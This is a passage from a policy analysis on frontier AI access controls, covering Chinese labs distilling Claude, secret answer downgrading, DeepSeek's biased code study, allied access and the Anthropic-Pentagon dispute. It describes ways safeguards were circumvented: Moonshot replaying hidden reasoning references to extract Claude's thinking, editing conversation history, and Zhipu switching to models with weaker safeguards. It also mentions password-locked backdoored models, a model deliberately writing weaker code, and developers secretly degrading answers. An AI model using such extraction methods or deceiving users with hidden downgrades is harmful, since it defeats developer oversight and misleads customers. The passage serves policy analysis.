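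*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators in June that Alibaba's AI laboratory made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. This period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added. The later count includes at least 122 million exchanges that the earlier one didn't, so either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed most of it.

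These totals measure unauthorised use, not training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for training models.

The companies particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, because this teaches a model how to solve problems. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which lets Claude resume its earlier thinking later in a conversation. Moonshot saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in new sessions. Anthropic has since had Claude summarise its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, it also began preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a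 common way of making Claude reveal its reasoning.

Distillation undermines access tiers because a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model can gain dangerous skills in biology or cybersecurity from exchanges that contain little about either subject. A filter that blocks only dangerous topics would miss those exchanges.

Filters still made some difference. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, though this ranking doesn't show how much the distilled material contributed. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill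 Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

Because their questions were relayed, people whom Anthropic excludes were also using Claude without knowing it. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, used what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a single person's movements, but the answers may have come from Claude.

### What the accused companies and China replied

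On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

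The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. None of the six companies named in the agencies' advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Its defence of distillation doesn't address the more specific charges about fake accounts and stolen cards.

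Outsiders can't easily check those charges. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and account details to particular laboratories, and in some cases to named staff, but it hasn't released the underlying records. It also competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter controls on the chips they need. OpenAI and the agencies reached similar findings, which makes Anthropic's more credible, although the agencies relied partly on industry disclosures.

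The effect on particular models is more doubtful. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers found evidence of distillation lacking and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. The agencies later alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5. But Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3 when Shen's article appeared, and Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total by then, so Fable 5's answers could have helped only late in Kimi K3's training. Answers from older Claude models may have helped for much longer.

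### Restricting the computing power

Chinese companies also need chips to use what they collect, and many have rented them in data centres outside China, which let them use advanced Nvidia chips without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

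A distiller who loses an account to a ban can buy another within hours, but one who loses a data centre to the rule can't quickly replace it. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. If the sources are right, the rule could lengthen approved defenders' head start more than better filters would. In early December, the rule was too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

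### Refusing, downgrading openly or downgrading in secret

When a developer suspects that a request comes from a distiller, it can respond in several ways:

| Response | What a wrongly suspected customer sees | What a real distiller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and ban the account | A refusal or a closed account | Open another account |
| Openly use a weaker model | A notice that another model answered | Collect the weaker answers or switch accounts |
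| Secretly give worse answers | Nothing unusual | Keep collecting poor material until it notices |

Anthropic uses both open responses. It blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they belong to a distillation campaign. For Fable 5, it used its open fallback to Opus 4.8, so that a distiller can learn only from a less capable model.

The US agencies recommended the secret response in their September advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the changes they suggested: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. According to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), the agencies meant this for cases where the developer has high confidence. They also wanted developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about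 any changes.

Secretly giving distillers worse answers has a practical advantage over refusing to answer. A distiller who gets a refusal knows at once to try another route, and some have software that switches automatically. A distiller who doesn't know that the answers have become worse may spend weeks training a model on them.

This deception only works if the distiller doesn't notice it. But the agencies report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A company that sends millions of requests through several routes can compare the answers, while a small business with one account can't. The deception may therefore work better on wrongly suspected customers than on distillers.

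Even an accurate detector would flag some honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers and 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 distillers and 495 honest customers. If the developer tells flagged customers that it has downgraded their service, many of the 495 will complain, and it can restore their service and learn how often the detector is wrong. If it keeps the downgrade secret, they have no reason to complain, and the developer may not learn the error rate.

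The harm depends on what the customer is doing. A change of style would hardly matter to someone drafting an advertisement, but shallower reasoning could make the model miss a flaw in a hospital's software. The staff might then install the software believing that someone had checked it. If the model had openly refused, they would have used another tool.

Secret downgrading also affects customers whom the developer never suspects. SecureWorld points out that since the advice is now public, any legitimate heavy user may wonder whether the answers it gets have become worse. Users objected strongly in June to Fable 5's hidden limits for AI researchers. Evaluators may have similar doubts about the answers they get, because testing a model involves sending many similar prompts, much as a distiller does.

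A developer can avoid most of these problems by changing what all users get. For example, Anthropic shows summaries of Claude's reasoning, which makes copied conversations less useful for training, and no one has to decide who is a distiller. However, honest users lose some detail about how the model reached its answer. For individual suspects, the open fallback is a better default than secret downgrading because it makes mistakes visible.

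### When DeepSeek wrote weaker code

*CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (November 2025) shows how hard it is for a user to notice worse answers. Researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results.

Researchers gave an AI model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 different wordings, many of which added a detail about the customer or its location. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses, and another AI model rated the security of the code. With no added detail, 19% of the responses contained severe flaws. When the prompt placed the customer in Tibet and described the program as part of an industrial control system, the share rose to 27.2%.

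The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then refused to give it.

CrowdStrike thought the effect was more likely accidental than the result of DeepSeek training the model to sabotage these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to follow official values, and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association may then have affected unrelated work such as programming.

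Other explanations are possible. Code connected with these places in the training data may be of lower quality, or unusual details in a prompt may distract the model. Chance may also have contributed, because each wording produced only 250 responses and the largest of 120 differences will usually overstate the real effect. The rating model could also have made mistakes. The refusals are stronger evidence that political training changed the model's behaviour, because they are easy to recognise and much more frequent.

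Whatever the cause, a single customer would probably not notice the difference. Of ten programs requested, about two would normally have severe flaws, compared with about three with the Tibetan wording. CrowdStrike needed thousands of responses to detect the difference. An American company that secretly worsened its answers would be just as hard to catch, and customers it wrongly suspected would have to trust its assurance that their answers were still correct.

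### Britain first, then the European Union

Allied countries got access to the restricted models at different times. British organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in April. According to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*, no one else in Europe had early access. At one meeting, EU banks were told that they should greatly increase their cybersecurity spending to prepare for such models.

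After several weeks of talks with the European Commission, Anthropic agreed to include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in the June 2 expansion of Project Glasswing. NATO, Samsung, the phone company SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency also joined. The EU had waited about eight weeks from the project's launch. The open-weight comparisons suggest that defenders have a head start of only four to seven months, so a delay that long would use up much of it.

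OpenAI approached allied governments sooner. In April it began briefing the members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that it could vet them for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. By early June, OpenAI had also promised organisations in the EU access to the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

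### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

ENISA had little time to benefit from the newest model, Mythos 5. Glasswing members had it for three days before the shutdown, and only American organisations got it back at first, so membership alone did not restore an ally's access.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the allied reaction as mixed. More than 100 senior American and allied specialists signed an open letter against the restrictions, and some prominent figures called them an own goal. But the think tank found that American and European security experts still trusted each other, because they had worked together for years against attacks by hostile states.

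European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, says that they did not discuss the directive. The company heads called for a US-led international coalition to set rules for access to advanced models. This could give allies some say in rules that they now learn about afterwards.

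RUSI objects mainly that nobody outside the US government can see how it decides. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under published law. The American threshold for a covered model is classified, so an allied government can't predict which model the next restriction will affect.

By December, allies had more access than in April, but that access was little more certain. People abroad could use the public Fable models again, and security workers abroad could apply to Anthropic's verification programme. But the US government helped review applications for the top tier and could still restore the June controls. The European Commission's July action plan is meant to create a more regular way to get access to advanced models.

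### Common software and more places to leak

The best argument for sharing with allies is that they run the same software. A flaw in Windows is as dangerous in a Paris hospital as in a Chicago one, and when a Korean company finds and reports it, Microsoft can fix it for both. Attackers also move between connected organisations, so a weak supplier in an allied country can give them a way into an American organisation.

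The United States also needs allies' help to enforce its own controls. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea make essential parts of the equipment for producing advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export controls on advanced AI will be credible without those countries. Governments that suddenly lose access to advanced AI have less reason to support American restrictions that cost their own companies sales.

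The argument for limiting membership is that access can leak from any new member. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. An allied agency may also contain a spy or keep a flaw secret for its own intelligence work. More members could also slow the service for the US government, which The Next Web reported was one of the White House's worries in April.

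These are good reasons to check each organisation carefully, but weaker reasons to exclude whole allied countries. The arithmetic is the same for 150 American companies as for 150 European ones. The best-documented leak of Mythos Preview came through Anthropic's own contractors, and leaving ENISA out did not prevent it. A well-protected European agency may be safer than a poorly protected American supplier.

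Anthropic could also give some allies scan results instead of direct access to the model, as it does with Claude Security, so a spy would have much less to steal. This would suit hospitals and small ministries better than an agency such as ENISA, which needs to test the model itself to advise others.

### Where excluded countries turn

Some companies saw the shutdown as an opportunity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Fugu Ultra, a system from Japan's Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models. The company advertised it as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But because the system relies on American companies' models, it protects customers from losing access to one model, not from a restriction on all of them.

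Governments and companies also announced plans for their own models. Domyn, an Italian company, said its open-source Europa model would support all 24 official EU languages, and a group including BAE Systems said it would design Britain's first fully sovereign advanced model. The shutdown may not have caused these plans, because projects of this size take much longer than a few days to prepare. Similar efforts in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia also have other motives, such as better support for local languages. But the shutdown gave supporters of these projects a new argument and made the cost easier to defend.

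A company can download an open-weight model the same day, while a domestic one takes years to build. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on the "huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on one index at about a fifth of the cost, so many customers would choose such models even if they could rely on American ones.

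No one has published figures on how many organisations switched because of the shutdown. The clearest case of restrictions driving a defender to a Chinese model is still Hugging Face, an American company, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July because of refusals, not its nationality. Allies have a stronger reason to prepare a substitute, since they can lose access even when they meet every condition the developer sets. They also have better substitutes than they did in June. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which any ally could download, had roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests, although the German Marshall Fund had expected Chinese models to remain behind for some time.

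## Military and intelligence customers

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. This account comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

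Military and spy agencies fit access tiers less easily than health agencies do, because the tiers mostly separate protective work from harmful work. An army has lawful reasons to do harm, and a spy agency breaks into other people's computers as part of its job.

### What Claude Gov relaxes

Anthropic makes the Claude Gov models for US national security agencies that work with classified information. These models refuse less when they handle classified material. They are also better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to these agencies, and cybersecurity data. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025 through other companies' platforms.

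A developer can relax the model's behaviour, the usage policy in the contract, or its own view of what the customer does. Lin's ruling describes all three for Claude Gov:

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Filters can block a request | Fewer refusals with classified material, and a monitor that can't block anything |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's full list of prohibited uses | Allows offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
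| Developer's view | Reviewers can read flagged conversations | Anthropic can't see the prompts |

Permission and oversight don't have to change together. Testers with Red Team Access get a more helpful model but normally have to let Anthropic store their conversations, whereas the Pentagon got more permission and less oversight.

The Pentagon, in turn, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

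### What Anthropic can check on a classified network

Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic's head of public sector stated these facts, and the government did not rebut them in court.

Anthropic has most of its influence before it delivers a model, when it trains the model and negotiates the contract. Afterwards, it can ask a contractor how the military used Claude, and it could sue over a breach of contract if it ever learned of one. It can also decline to supply the next model. The old one would keep working, but better models appear every few months, so the military's loss would grow over time.

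An inspector general with the right clearance could review the stored risk scores and report to Congress on whether the military had kept to the contract, without showing Anthropic any secrets.

### What other companies offer

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and xAI advertised custom models for national security work, and Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI. Meta had already changed its usage policy in 2024 to let US defense agencies and their contractors use its Llama models. The policy was the only restriction Meta could relax, because Llama's weights are open and anyone can run and retrain the models.

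On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. The company said the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, or for directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep staff with security clearances involved. These measures would give OpenAI more control after deployment than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, but its limit on weapons would depend partly on policies that the Pentagon can change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the press.

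The other companies have not published full contracts. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so newer agreements presumably include it.

### The demand for any lawful use

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

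Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

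The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formalized the designation under two laws.

The government later conceded that neither law supported the wider ban on contractors. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation under one of the laws still allowed contractors to use Claude for other customers, and even to use it under a general license to write software for a national security system.

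### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Voters can replace a president and Congress can forbid a practice, but neither can remove a company's executives. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

A supplier's limits could also endanger an operation. A warship facing a swarm of missiles may have no time for an officer to approve each shot, and an AI system that fires by itself may break a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, depending on how one reads the contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 to call them in real time if he needed an exception. The ship's crew would have no time for that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations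 beyond its usage policy.

Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

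The fear of a sudden shutdown does not fit what is known about the technology. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

That narrower risk is real. Password-locked models show that a developer can train a model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears, and the Pentagon's tests of a new version might never include that phrase. But any supplier could do the same with its own model, so the risk isn't specific to Anthropic. It is a good reason to test every model and to keep several suppliers.

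Michael himself argues for using several suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes so often.

### Anthropic's case for two limits

Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in his February refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

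He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He objected to them mainly because, he wrote, today's best AI systems make too many mistakes for this use. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on making the systems more reliable.

He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them for millions of people. An AI model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance, which Congress had no reason to consider when it wrote the law.

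Better models would weaken the first argument but strengthen the second, since they would make surveillance more thorough. The second is also harder for the Pentagon to answer by pointing to democratic control, because Congress may take years to update the law and the military could use the model in the meantime.

The objection to both restrictions is that a company would be setting rules that no legislature had passed. Anthropic replied that it was only declining to sell a product for two purposes. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor and offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon had simply switched contractors, each side could have kept to its principles.

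### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws send challenges to different places. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in her case on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. Both courts have since ruled:

| | Lin's court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
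|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense procurement law, first passed in the 2011 defense bill | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Does openly refusing contract terms count? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
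| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stays |

The difference in wording explains much of the conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the older law as aimed at covert acts, which would not include an open argument over a contract. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with that reading but found the 2018 law broader. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports in its article *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive needed. On that reading, Anthropic met the definition because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

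Lin and the appeals court's majority disagreed over free speech, for reasons the wording does not explain. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions, and that Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance" in his announcement. The Pentagon's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, after finishing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

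The majority also worried about what restricted models might do in combat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label. Unpredictability as a reason would apply to any large AI model.

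Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, a developer that withholds a capability from the Pentagon may not only lose a customer, as it might with a bank, but also be treated as a security threat.

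### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

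The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Claude. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that military users of Maven, a system built by the contractor Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so his comparison is weak evidence about the models. No court has ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude again, so a legal win for Anthropic might not bring the work back.

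### The NSA in April, CISA in June

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. Lin's ruling cites press reports that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview by about mid-April. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Lin found such cooperation hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, waited longer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on June 17 that the agency had received full access about a week earlier. The White House had not yet given CISA clear rules for using the model.

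CISA therefore got full access about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and roughly two months after the NSA reportedly started using it. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, while CISA's work is defensive. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, CISA lost about a third to a half of its head start while it waited.

In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a central role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and it can't judge which models are dangerous without trying them. But access for testing doesn't have to include permission to use a model in spying. A developer could give the NSA's testers a model on separate systems for a fixed period and require a separate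 agreement for using it in operations. The developer would still depend on the agency to keep testing and operations apart, since it may be unable to see what happens on a classified network.

### Which software flaws the government keeps secret

An agency that both attacks and defends computer systems has to decide whether to tell the software's maker about each flaw it finds. If it does, everyone can get a patch, but the agency loses a way into foreign computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, Americans who use the software stay exposed.

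The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. Other agencies have five working days to object. If they can't agree, a board decides, with members from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and other departments. The members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. Each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept.

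The danger of keeping a software flaw secret became clear in 2017. For years, the NSA had used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers obtained the tool and published it that April. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, ransomware that hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

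Capable AI models make secrecy less useful, because other people with similar models are more likely to find the same flaw. If someone else has a chance *r* of finding it each month, the chance that they find it within a year is

1 − (1 − *r*)¹²

If attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw the government has kept secret, they have about an 11% chance of finding it within a year. If the monthly chance is 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%, and a yearly review would come too late for most of the flaws the government had kept. These rates are invented, but they show why agencies should review the flaws they keep more often as attackers' models improve.

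The process may also be too slow to handle the number of flaws. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through it, according to an unclassified report that Senator Ron Wyden released. Anthropic's models alone have found about 6,000 confirmed flaws in open-source software. Agencies could not debate that many one at a time. They could disclose flaws in widely used American software by default and have the board review only the exceptions that an agency is willing to defend. Because maintainers are overloaded, agencies would have to send them the most dangerous flaws first.

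The process covers individual flaws, not the models that find them, so it doesn't determine which agency gets a new model first. If CISA got access on the same day as the NSA, it could find and report flaws itself, and Homeland Security would have its own evidence when the board meets.
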